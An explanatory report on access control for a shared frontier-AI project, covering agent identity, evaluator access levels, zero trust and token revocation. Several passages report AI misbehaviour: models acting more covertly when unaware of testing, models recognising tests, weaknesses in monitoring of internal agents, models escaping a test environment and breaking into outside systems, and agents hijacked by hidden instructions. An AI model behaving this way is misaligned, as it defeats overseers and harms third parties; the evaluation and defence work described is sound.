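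Suppose A's program needs files from a storage service in B's trust domain. Each domain publishes a *bundle* of the public keys needed to check its certificates. B's service checks the program's certificate against A's bundle, and A's program checks the service's certificate against B's bundle. The SPIFFE federation standard recommends fetching bundles every five minutes if the publisher sets no interval. It also recommends publishing a new key three to five intervals before using it, which is 15 to 25 minutes at the five-minute interval, so that partners have it in time.

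B must keep A's bundle separate from D's. If B merged them, it would accept a certificate signed with any key in the merged bundle, so someone who stole D's signing key could forge the identity of a program at A. With separate bundles, the thief could forge only the identities of D's programs, and B could reject all of D's certificates by dropping D's bundle.

### AI agents and borrowed authority

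An AI agent can get a certificate the same way as any other program, but it chooses many of its actions while running and often uses a person's authority to carry them out.

Suppose a researcher at organisation A gives an agent her own login so that it can summarise old experiments. The log later shows that her account was used to open 40,000 files at three in the morning, but not whether she, the agent or someone with her stolen password opened them. If A closes the account to stop the agent, it also locks her out.

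If the agent has its own account, an OAuth extension allows its token to identify both the researcher who delegated the task and the agent doing it. The log should also record the task, who approved it and when the permission ends. If the agent passes some of the work to another agent, the log should include the whole chain of delegation. Otherwise, the second agent's actions can be traced only to the first agent.

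Certificates alone don't identify which agent did what, because two copies of an agent that match the same SPIFFE entry get the same name, even if they are working for different people. A therefore needs either a separate identity for each task or a task number in every log entry.

NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The project would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and trace the prompts and data behind its actions. Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They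 also ask whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from several sources. Such an answer could expose secrets that A keeps in separate compartments.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The notice still described the demonstration as planned. The proposal covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources. If D's agent asks A for access, A knows the company behind it but must rely on D to say which employee it represents. The first version of the project may therefore offer little help with the agents that are hardest to identify in a shared environment.

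Knowing which agent acted doesn't show whether an attacker had manipulated it through instructions hidden in a document. A therefore also needs a way to stop an agent mid-task. Separate agent accounts make this practical, because A can stop one agent while its user and the other agents keep working.

### From a hospital login to a running job

Weber, an invented researcher at C, wants to test A's model on made-up patient histories. No real records leave Germany. The test program will run in the weight enclave on B's machines, and A's researchers will read the scores.

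| Step | What happens | Who vouches for what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C checks Weber's identity when hiring her | C vouches that Weber is a real person and works there |
| 2 | Weber logs in at C with a hardware security key | C vouches that the person logging in holds Weber's key |
| 3 | C sends a signed statement to A's upload service, which checks the signature | C vouches for Weber to A; A decides whether she may upload |
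| 4 | Weber uploads the program. A scans and approves it, registers it and records her as its author | A vouches for the program |
| 5 | A machine in the enclave proves its identity with a key in its security chip | B vouches that this key belongs to that machine, having given A a list of keys at installation |
| 6 | The program starts, and the helper asks the operating system about it | B's machine supplies the facts; A's identity server vouches for the program's name by signing the certificate |
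| 7 | The program fetches its test questions from a storage service that B supplies inside the enclave | A vouches for the program, B for the storage service |
| 8 | The program sends the questions to the model server | A vouches for both |

Weber's login ends at step 3. The program never receives her password or token, so a thief who broke into the program could not use it to log in to the hospital. A's record at step 4 links the program to Weber. If A failed to keep that record, the certificate would still identify the program, but nobody could tell from the enclave's logs that Weber had written it.

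## Giving each user only the access the work needs

Once A's systems can recognise Weber and her program, they need rules for what each may do. Least privilege is harder to apply in a shared project than in a single company, because A knows little about the daily work at B, C and D, and managers there have more reason to ask for broad permissions than for narrow ones.

### Rules based on roles or attributes

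Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then puts people in it. For D's staff, A might write:

> Anyone in the role "D evaluator" may run tests on the model.

This rule is easy to understand, and a list of the role's members shows who can run tests. But the rule lets every evaluator at D test every version of the model, from any laptop, for as long as they stay in the role.

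A can narrow the rule by creating more roles, but their number grows quickly. A project with four employers, three workstreams and five kinds of job would need 60 roles to cover every combination, or 120 if it also separated company laptops from personal ones. Many of these roles would have no members, and a busy administrator might put a new person in an existing role that is slightly too broad.

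Attribute-based access control avoids this by checking facts when a request arrives. As Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, define it, the system compares attributes of the user, the object and the operation with a policy. It may also consider conditions such as the time of day. A's rule might become:

> Allow a test if the user's employer is D, the user and the model version belong to the same workstream, D manages the laptop, and the user's end date has not passed.

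A can add a fourth workstream without changing this rule. But it is harder to see who has access, because A has to check the conditions for each person. The facts the rule relies on can also be out of date. Suppose D moves an evaluator to a contract with A's main competitor on Monday, D's personnel office updates its records on Friday, and A copies those records on Sunday night. For almost a week, A's system would apply the rule correctly and still admit the wrong person. NIST's later guidance on attributes covers their veracity and readiness as well as their security, according to MeriTalk.

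The end date is the most dependable attribute in the rule because A sets it in advance and it takes effect even if D reports nothing. The state of a laptop is the least dependable because it can change within minutes and only D can see it. A could therefore use a few roles for the main kinds of job, narrow each role's access with attributes, and give every user an end date in case D forgets to report a change.

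### Access that ends unless somebody renews it

Suppose a technician at B has to repair a server in the staging area ten times a year, for two hours each time. With permanent administrator rights, the technician's account would have those rights for all 8,760 hours of the year. With *temporary elevation*, the account normally lacks them. The technician requests them for a named server and task, somebody at A approves the request, and the system withdraws the rights after two hours. A thief with the technician's password could then do serious damage during only 20 hours a year. Temporary elevation helps less against an intruder who hides on the technician's laptop and waits for the next repair.

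Expiry by default applies the same idea to every permission. If an evaluator's access lapses because somebody forgot to renew it, the evaluator complains and A fixes it, whereas probably nobody notices an old account that somebody forgot to delete. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes accounts that disable themselves among the safeguards AI companies could borrow from other industries. Hurel and colleagues add contract terms for finding dormant accounts.

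If access expires, A could also quietly end an embarrassing test by not renewing D's accounts. The partners could agree that D keeps its access until the test ends unless A gives a specific security reason for withdrawing it.

*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. For example, a researcher who writes a program for the weight enclave can't also approve it, and an administrator who grants access can't delete the record of it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. Dual authorisation is stricter, because two people must approve the same action.

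Permissions also need periodic review, because people change jobs and keep their old access. If 300 people have 12 permissions each, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each permission needs ten hours. Most managers would probably approve the whole list without reading it. A shorter list would work better, showing only permissions unused for 90 days and those held by people who have changed workstream.

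### How small permissions add up

Suppose one of A's researchers can't read the weights but can edit a test script that a program in the enclave runs every night. That program can read the weights. Unless somebody checks her edits, she can make the program copy the weights for her, even though a list of people with access to the weights would not include her.

To find such cases, A can draw its permissions as a network, with an arrow from each user or program to whatever it can read, change or control. A user's real access includes everything they can reach by following the arrows. The arrows may run through several companies, so A needs to know what permissions the other partners have granted to complete the network.

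Information can also become more harmful when combined with other access. A list of a model's known weaknesses does little harm by itself, but someone who can also query the model can try them out. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, point out that access to one component of a model may reveal information about another, so they warn against treating access as a single scale on which each step has predictable effects.

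A small permission can also expose a lot when it is used many times. In distillation, someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. If each of D's 40 evaluators could ask 5,000 questions a day, together they could collect 5.6 million answers in four weeks. A therefore needs to limit the total number of questions from D as well as the number from each account.

### What an evaluator can get instead of the weights

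The simplest arrangement is *queries only*, in which D's evaluators send text to the model and read its answers. A can make this more informative by showing the model's written reasoning, switching off the filters around it, or providing a "helpful-only" version that A has not trained to refuse. Otherwise, a refusal may hide what the model can do.

*Token probabilities* show how likely the model was to say something else. Before choosing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It converts the score *z*ᵢ of token *i* into a probability:

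*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer on average once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who could only read answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the evaluator could submit that answer and get back its probability, one request would be enough, though the result would apply only to that exact wording.

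Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. This works because the model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a longer list of scores, one for each possible token. With enough sets of scores, an outsider can calculate the length of the internal list.

*Activations* are the numbers a model produces internally while it processes text. An evaluator can train a probe, a simple program that detects a pattern in these numbers, such as one that appears when the model recognises a test. The evaluator can also strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

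*Fine-tuning through an interface* lets D train the model further without receiving the weights. D uploads examples, A's system trains a copy of the model on them, and D queries the copy. If a little training brings out an ability that the model seemed to lack, the model probably already had it. But D can then query a model whose safeguards may no longer work, so A should isolate the copy from its other systems and delete it after the test.

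With *full weights*, evaluators can calculate anything they like, including gradients, which show how small changes to the model would affect its output. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could do this work without taking the files away, either through an interface or at the developer's offices.

Because of the cap on data leaving A's enclave, it is easier to bring the analysis to the model. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, sending out the activations for one token at 10 kB per second would take more than five minutes. Even sending just the probabilities for a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens would take 26 seconds. If D sends its probe into the enclave instead, only a score of a few bytes has to come out.

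### The RUSI taskforce's levels and ratings

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues published a framework for deciding which of these permissions to grant and how to protect them. It draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 people involved included evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI labs. Google, which has its own models to protect, sponsored the framework. The framework covers closed models and private evaluators, but not government regulators.

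It uses three access levels, adapted from those of Charnock and colleagues.

- **AL1, or black-box access:** the evaluator sees the model's final answers and refusals and gets basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** the evaluator also gets raw reasoning, logits, selected activations and fine-tuning.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** the evaluator gets the full weights, architecture, activations and training data, with comprehensive documentation.

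Papers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning and helpful-only models in AL1 and require at least 20 business days for testing. Hurel and colleagues don't offer raw reasoning until AL2 and set no minimum testing time. If A promised D "AL1 access", they could disagree about what that included, so their contract should list the actual permissions.

The main part of the framework is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each threat. The summary lists six types of access and a later chapter lists seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. Its eight columns cover seven kinds of security risk and one possible outcome, the use of the model to cause harm. Some combinations have no rating.

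| Type of access | Threats rated high | Number rated medium | Number rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Bypassing safeguards | 4 | 2 |
| Reading model internals | Model theft; accidental exposure | 4 | 0 |
| Changing model internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts its approval | 3 | 0 |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | None | 4 | 1 |
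| Training data | Reconstructing the model's abilities; accidental exposure | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | 3 | 2 |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that outlasts its approval | 1 | 0 |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its approval | 4 | 2 |

Permission to change a model's internals has four high ratings, and no other type of permission has more than two. Someone with this permission could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Fine-tuning a separate copy is much less dangerous, as long as nobody can deploy that copy.

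The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without the access in question. It does not measure how often such attacks happen or how much damage they do. For example, the theft of weights by someone who can read them and the accidental exposure of test results are both rated high, although the theft would usually be far worse for A.

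Some of the matrix's judgements are also questionable. The text describes queries and evaluation data as the least risky types overall, but each has a high rating, while configuration has no high ratings. The matrix marks lasting access as not applicable to people who can read model internals, but an evaluator who could still read the weights after a contract ended could copy each new version. The matrix is useful as a checklist, but A should not add up the ratings to decide what D may do.

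### How much access outside evaluators need

A could avoid many of these risks by allowing only queries. Most outside evaluators get only this much access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The objection is that such limited access leads to weak evaluations.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made an early and influential case that rigorous audits require more than querying a model and seeing its outputs. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs affects what they find. Without seeing inside the model, they may also misunderstand why it gave an answer.

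Charnock and colleagues argued in January 2026 that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability. Evaluators also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

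Brundage and colleagues add that even a thorough test of one model can mislead, because a company may use other versions internally with fewer safeguards. Auditors therefore also need documents, interviews and access to internal systems.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with queries because they are the minimum for an informative audit, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how a system would behave in practice. But a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

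Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary query access doesn't allow. When Anthropic tested another model, Mythos Preview, it found written signs that the model recognised a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes found unwritten signs in 6.5%.

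This is good evidence that tests for deception need more than query access. The evidence matters less when D only wants to know whether a filter blocks a list of known attacks. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access and developers in refusing it, so A and D should agree on what each test needs.

Evaluators can get deeper access without being handed the weights. Apollo Research suggested two ways to do this in its account of the 2024 argument: software that lets evaluators analyse a model's internals without copying them, and a secure room for viewing the weights. Brundage and colleagues also recommend monitored company laptops and supervised work on site. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already provide AL2, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

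Since then, several trials have gone beyond ordinary queries. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which outsiders worked much like employees. In March 2026 one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or examine the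 infrastructure data directly, so working inside a company's offices doesn't guarantee deep access. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

In a technical trial reported in November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from the industry group MLCommons (*Double Blind Evals*). The test ran inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Google did not see the questions, and the evaluators received overall scores but not the model's weights.

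The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so it was not a neutral host. The trial also tested the model's answers, not its internals. It is strong evidence that developers can test a model on questions they can't read, but weaker evidence that evaluators can safely study a large model's activations.

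*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but also a gap between what is possible and what companies have built. The trials fit that description, and they justify giving D more than query access, but not sending D a copy of the weights.

### Access for six roles

In the invented project, D's evaluators therefore get raw reasoning and token probabilities by default, and can ask to run probes inside the enclave. They may fine-tune only a copy of the model, which A deletes after the test. B's technicians get much less access, because infrastructure access is powerful and Hurel and colleagues judge it the hardest kind to detect and revoke. The time limits below are invented.

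| Role | Routine access | With temporary approval | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's researcher | Code and results in their own compartment; submitting programs to the enclave | Another compartment's files, for one week | Weight files; D's test questions |
| A's enclave engineer | Alerts and performance figures | Login to one enclave machine, for four hours | Approving their own requests; moving weights alone |
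| B's technician | Power, cooling and fault codes | Escorted entry to replace a part, for two hours | Logging in to machines that hold weights; taking drives away |
| C's researcher | The patient records that their hospital work requires | Submitting a test program to A, for 30 days | Weight files; D's test questions |
| D's data worker | The current batch of files to label | None | The model; A's code; other workers' batches |
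| D's evaluator | Queries, raw reasoning and selected token probabilities, for 28 days | Probes or a fine-tuned copy, for one named test | Downloading weights; changing the model in service |

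## Rechecking access while it is in use

*Continuous verification* means rechecking a user, device or program during a session and not only at login. A permission may stop being appropriate within hours of being granted. For example, an evaluator's laptop can pick up malicious software, or D can dismiss the evaluator halfway through a test.

### How NIST's design handles a request

NIST describes the usual design in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). Suppose Silva, an evaluator at D, asks to query A's model.

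1. The request reaches a *policy enforcement point*, a gateway in front of the model server. No request can get to the server any other way.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the *policy administrator*, which passes it to the *policy engine*.
3. The engine compares the request with A's rules and with current information about Silva and his laptop. It allows or refuses the request and logs the decision.
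4. If the answer is yes, the administrator tells the gateway to open a connection and issues any token the session needs.
5. The gateway monitors the connection. If the engine later withdraws its approval, the administrator tells the gateway to close it.

These components communicate over a separate channel that ordinary users and programs can't reach.

The engine's signals include user records, the state of the device, reports of new attacks, and logs of recent activity. A has to get some of these from its partners. A could ask D to install A's monitoring software on D's laptops, but D has other clients and might refuse. NIST's alternative is a web portal, which requires no installation and suits joint projects. But with a portal, A can inspect a laptop only while it is connected.

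An engine can require every condition to hold, or it can add up a score:

*S* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if signal *i* looks normal and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the weight A gives that signal. In a made-up example, a hardware-key login adds 40 points, a laptop in good order 30, a familiar network 15 and a normal pattern of activity 15. Queries require 50 points, raw reasoning 65 and a probe 85. Scores allow a graded response, but good signals can outweigh a serious problem. A should therefore keep some firm requirements, such as an end date that has not passed.

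An engine that evaluates each request separately is faster than one that takes recent activity into account, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the user's permissions. NIST gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is legitimate on its own, so detecting the suspicious total requires a record of earlier requests.

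### Several clouds and several owners

NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (SP 800-207A, 2023) extends the design to a company whose programs run in several clouds. A central layer sets common rules, and a local controller in each cluster of machines applies them through small gateways beside the programs. If one controller fails, the other clusters keep working. The central layer can shut down a controller if attackers have taken over all its machines. An isolated network such as A's weight enclave needs a local controller because it can't depend on one outside the network.

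According to the NIST guidance, programs would ideally authenticate each other at every request, but this would slow applications too much, so they do it when they open a connection. To limit the risk, NIST recommends keeping connections short, sometimes only 15 to 30 minutes. It also recommends combining rules about identities with rules about network locations, so that one set can catch traffic that a mistake in the other lets through.

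A single central layer suits one company better than four, because neither A nor C would let the other write the rules for its assets, such as A's weights or C's patient records. Each owner could instead run the policy engine for its own assets and accept warnings from the others as signals.

### A session that turns suspicious

Using the made-up scores, Silva's day might go like this.

| Time | What happens | Score | A's response |
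|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Silva logs in at D with a hardware key, from his usual office | 100 | Allows queries, raw reasoning and an approved probe |
| 10:40 | D finds an unapproved program on his laptop and tells A | 70 | Withdraws the probe |
| 12:02 | Requests with Silva's token start arriving from another country | 55 | Withdraws raw reasoning |
| 12:05 | The session asks for 90 stored transcripts in three minutes; Silva usually opens 20 to 30 a day | 40 | Refuses the requests, pauses the session and asks for a fresh login |
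| 12:07 | Nobody completes the login | n/a | Ends the session and warns D |

Silva is at lunch with the hardware key in his pocket. The program on his laptop has copied his token, but the thief can't use it to log in again. D then closes Silva's other sessions and warns B, where he also has an account for reporting faults.

The fresh login works here because the thief is someone other than Silva. If Silva were stealing the transcripts himself, he would touch the key and carry on, so A would also need to limit how many he could open.

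### How one organisation warns another

D's warning at 10:40 needs a format that A's systems can process. Before 2025, no global standard existed for sending such warnings after a login. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes identity standards, approved three in September of that year. One covers the delivery of security warnings, another covers changes to sessions, and the third covers changes to accounts.

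A subscribes to a stream of events from D. When Silva's laptop fails its check, D sends a short signed message that identifies the sender, recipient, device and change. A verifies the signature before passing the event to its policy engine. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential, a laptop that no longer meets the rules, and a move between low, medium and high risk. The message can include separate explanations for administrators and the user. A decides how to respond, so D can't assume that sending the message has ended Silva's access.

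The sender can push each event as it happens, or the recipient can collect events at intervals. A pushed event can arrive within seconds. If A instead collected events every five minutes, a thief could keep access for nearly five minutes longer.

If A receives no events, nothing may have happened or the connection may have broken. The framework from the OpenID Foundation (2025) therefore lets A request a test event by supplying an arbitrary string, which D must return in a signed message. An attacker may also unsubscribe A from events about a particular user, so the framework allows D to keep sending that user's events for a while afterwards.

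Products may still not work together. The July 2026 draft of *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires a product to support only one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials, or reporting changes in a device's compliance. D's product could meet this requirement by reporting compliance changes and A's by ending sessions, and neither would be able to process the other's messages. The working group decided in September to revise the draft and restart its review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). For now, the partners should agree on a list of events and test each one.

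### How long a stolen token keeps working

Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Someone who steals a token can therefore keep using it until it expires, even after an administrator closes the account. The table assumes that the thief has only this token and copies one file per second.

| | Valid for 24 hours | Valid for 5 minutes |
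|---|---|---|
| Longest possible use | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Average use, if the theft happens at a random moment | 12 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Files copied in that average time | 43,200 | 150 |
| Renewals per user in an eight-hour day | At most 1 | About 96 |
| Effect if the issuer fails for ten minutes | Few users notice | Every user loses access |

Short token lifetimes help less if one request yields a lot of data. The thieves who took Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes, so a five-minute token might have been enough. Short lifetimes also help less if the thief steals the *refresh token*, which a program uses to get new access tokens, because the thief can then keep renewing access until somebody notices. If that took three days, the exposure could last up to three days and five minutes with a five-minute token, or up to four days with a one-day token.

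Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It instead sends warnings between its login system, Entra, and services such as email. Because a warning can cancel a token early, Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. It aims for a nearly immediate response to warnings but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

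*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security consultancy ERNW, tested this system by triggering each kind of event and trying the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while the email service Exchange often took up to five minutes. Rules about network location took effect at once. The times are rough because they come from only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

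Limited coverage was a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources that ERNW could check, 33 supported early cancellation of tokens. Azure's services for storing files and secret keys showed no sign of support. Even on a service that does support it, the program requesting a token chooses whether that token can be cancelled early. A thief with an unprotected refresh token can therefore request a token that can't be cancelled early.

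The gaps matter especially in a shared project. Microsoft's system doesn't support guest accounts, which A might use for a small supplier. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach every service, so if A removes an evaluator from a group, it should also revoke their sessions. A could use five-minute tokens for transcripts and the weight enclave, and hour-long tokens with early cancellation for less sensitive files.

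### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The chance that a flagged session is malicious is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94%,

or about one in 106. If the project has 2,000 sessions a day, the detector produces about 20 false alarms daily and one real alert every five days or so. Staff who investigate a hundred harmless alerts for every real one will probably start closing them without looking.

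A better catch rate barely helps, because nearly all the alerts come from the much larger number of honest sessions.

| Change | False alarms per day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches every malicious session | 20 | 1.0% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 2 | 8.7% |
| A checks only 200 sensitive sessions, and these include all the malicious ones | 2 | 8.7% |
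| A second, independent check flags 90% of malicious and 5% of honest sessions among the alerts | 1 | 15% |

Narrower roles can produce both of the 8.7% results. If few people can open transcripts, A has fewer sessions to watch closely. Those people's work is also more predictable, so unusual activity stands out. Some detection becomes unnecessary. When a data worker may open only one batch of files, the gateway can refuse requests for any others without estimating whether they are suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues likewise make monitoring more intensive for people with more sensitive access.

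The second check works only if it adds new information. A business trip can change an evaluator's network, location and working hours at once, so treating these as three independent warnings would greatly overstate the likelihood that the session is malicious. A report from D that the laptop contains malicious software is more useful because it comes from a different source. The extra check also has a drawback, since the two together catch only about 86% of malicious sessions.

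Staged responses reduce the time lost to false alarms. If a fresh login takes 30 seconds, 20 false alarms a day take up ten minutes of users' time in total. If a person spent half an hour investigating each one, they would take ten hours. A could start by asking for a fresh login, then restrict the session if other signals look wrong, and have a person investigate only the few cases that remain. But if A sent too many login requests, honest users would soon learn to approve them without checking. NIST expects a period of tuning at the start, when a new system will refuse some legitimate requests.

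### When the policy engine fails

The policy engine is an attractive target. Someone who can edit its rules could grant an accomplice access to the weights, and attackers who controlled the policy administrator could open connections that the rules forbid. NIST recommends logging and auditing every configuration change. Two people should have to approve any change to A's most sensitive rules before it takes effect.

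An engine outage could stop the whole project. Running copies of the engine in several places makes this less likely, although a bad rule could still reach every copy. A must also decide what a gateway does when it can't reach any engine. For weights and transcripts, it should refuse new requests. For ordinary documents, it could let existing sessions continue for an hour. An attacker might cause an outage to exploit this exception, so it should never cover anything whose loss would seriously harm A.

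Long training jobs are harder to handle because stopping one wastes expensive computing time, and even a low false-alarm rate adds up over thousands of checks. In an invented example, a job uses 10,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour and saves its progress every hour. Stopping it at a random moment would waste half an hour of work on average. If restarting took another half-hour, each stop would cost about $30,000. With a check every five minutes and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, a 30-day job would stop about nine times, at a total cost of about $260,000.

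The job should therefore run under its own identity, as Weber's program does, and continue when its author's session ends. If something looked wrong, A could also block the program's output while letting the calculation continue to the next save.

The cap on data leaving the enclave makes this delay safer. At 10 kB per second, a thief could send out only 36 MB in an hour, less than a thousandth of even the 40 GB version of the weights. The cap would not stop someone from removing a disk, so waiting an hour would be a mistake in that case. Sabotage could also damage the weights without sending anything out, so A would have to keep earlier saved versions and return to one from before the suspicious activity.

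### Keeping a joint log

After an incident, the partners need to reconstruct what happened across all four organisations. If B kept the only log, it could alter the entries about its own administrators. Anyone who stole the log would also learn which accounts were worth attacking. NIST notes this danger for both stored activity data and the tools that hold access rules. It makes more sense for each partner to keep a detailed log of its own systems and to share a much shorter joint record.

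A *hash chain* can reveal tampering. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry *e*ₙ gets a code that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces before applying the function *H*. If B changed entry 500, the codes for that entry and all later ones would change. B could recalculate the whole chain, so each partner also sends its latest code to the others every minute. The code might be only 32 bytes long, small enough for the enclave's capped link.

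The chain can't show that an entry was true when B wrote it, or that B recorded everything. If an administrator switched off logging before copying a file, the chain would still be valid. Comparing logs helps because when Silva logs in, D records sending a statement and A records receiving it. An entry in only one of their logs needs to be explained.

Even accurate logs can reveal too much. A could learn from D's log which abilities D is testing before D reports its findings. A competitor could learn from B's log when A starts a large training run, and C's log could reveal that a particular patient had seen a cancer specialist. The joint record should therefore contain only the time, a random user number, the type of action and the decision. D could keep the full entry and a long random number private, and share a hash of the two together. If D hashed the entry alone, A could hash likely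 entries until one matched. In an investigation, D would disclose the entry and the number, and the others could check that D had not changed the entry since sharing the hash.

One security officer from each partner could have access to the joint record. Anyone requesting a full entry should name the incident under investigation, and the log should record who read what. The partners also have to tell their staff about the monitoring, and employee privacy law may restrict it. Warnings sent between partners also raise privacy problems. The OpenID Foundation notes that a partner could request updates about a named person and learn from an error message whether that person has an account. The Foundation therefore lets the sender accept the request without promising to send anything.

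### Evidence that zero trust reduces breaches

The reasoning behind zero trust is sound, because a stolen account is less useful if it opens fewer systems and stops working sooner. The evidence that organisations using zero trust suffer fewer breaches is much weaker.

*Understanding Zero Trust Security Implementations via the MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND Frameworks* (Menard, Reyes and Bateman, 2025) uses a decade of Verizon's breach data to infer which parts of zero trust the organisations had failed to adopt. Some parts were associated with more breaches and others with fewer. This design can't establish cause, because it infers adoption from the same breaches that adoption is supposed to prevent. Organisations may also add security measures after an attack, which would make the measures look harmful.

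Industry studies are more favourable. Woollacott's *Research shows the financial benefits of implementing zero trust* describes a study for Zscaler, which sells zero trust products, in which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan linked a lack of zero trust to large losses. SecurityBrief US covered research in which DXC, an IT services company, credited zero trust with reducing incidents. Both Zscaler and DXC have a commercial interest in these findings. Companies that adopt zero trust may also have larger security teams and newer equipment, which could account for some of the difference in losses and incidents.

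Zero trust is also a bundle of measures. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2025), a review of research from 2016 to 2025, includes continuous authentication, conditional access, changing assessments of trust, and least privilege. A study comparing adopters with other companies could not show A which of these measures was worth paying for. For a separate practice guide, NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 example systems from commercial technology. These are good evidence that companies can build such systems, but they don't measure breaches.

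The evidence for individual mechanisms is better because tests like ERNW's measure them directly. A could run its own version by revoking a test account at each partner every month, without warning, and recording how long each service kept accepting it.

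## Checking code and model files before they run

A user with a valid login, narrow permissions and an uninfected laptop can still unknowingly submit a harmful program. Most programs include code from many outside packages, and an attacker who alters one package can reach every machine that uses it. The partners therefore have to check files as well as the people who send them.

### One change on its way to a training job

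Suppose Ortiz, a programmer at B, has written a faster program for loading training data, and A wants to use it for a job in the weight enclave.

1. Ortiz records the change as a *commit*, a saved version of the code, and signs it with a key on his hardware device.
2. A programmer at A who had no part in writing the change reviews it and approves that exact commit.
3. A build system starts a fresh, isolated machine, fetches the approved code and the packages it needs, and turns them into a runnable program.
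4. The build system signs a record of the source code, the build instructions and the finished program. This record is the program's *provenance*.
5. A tests the program and signs it for use in the enclave.
6. When the job starts, an *admission check* verifies the signatures and the provenance, and blocks any program that fails.

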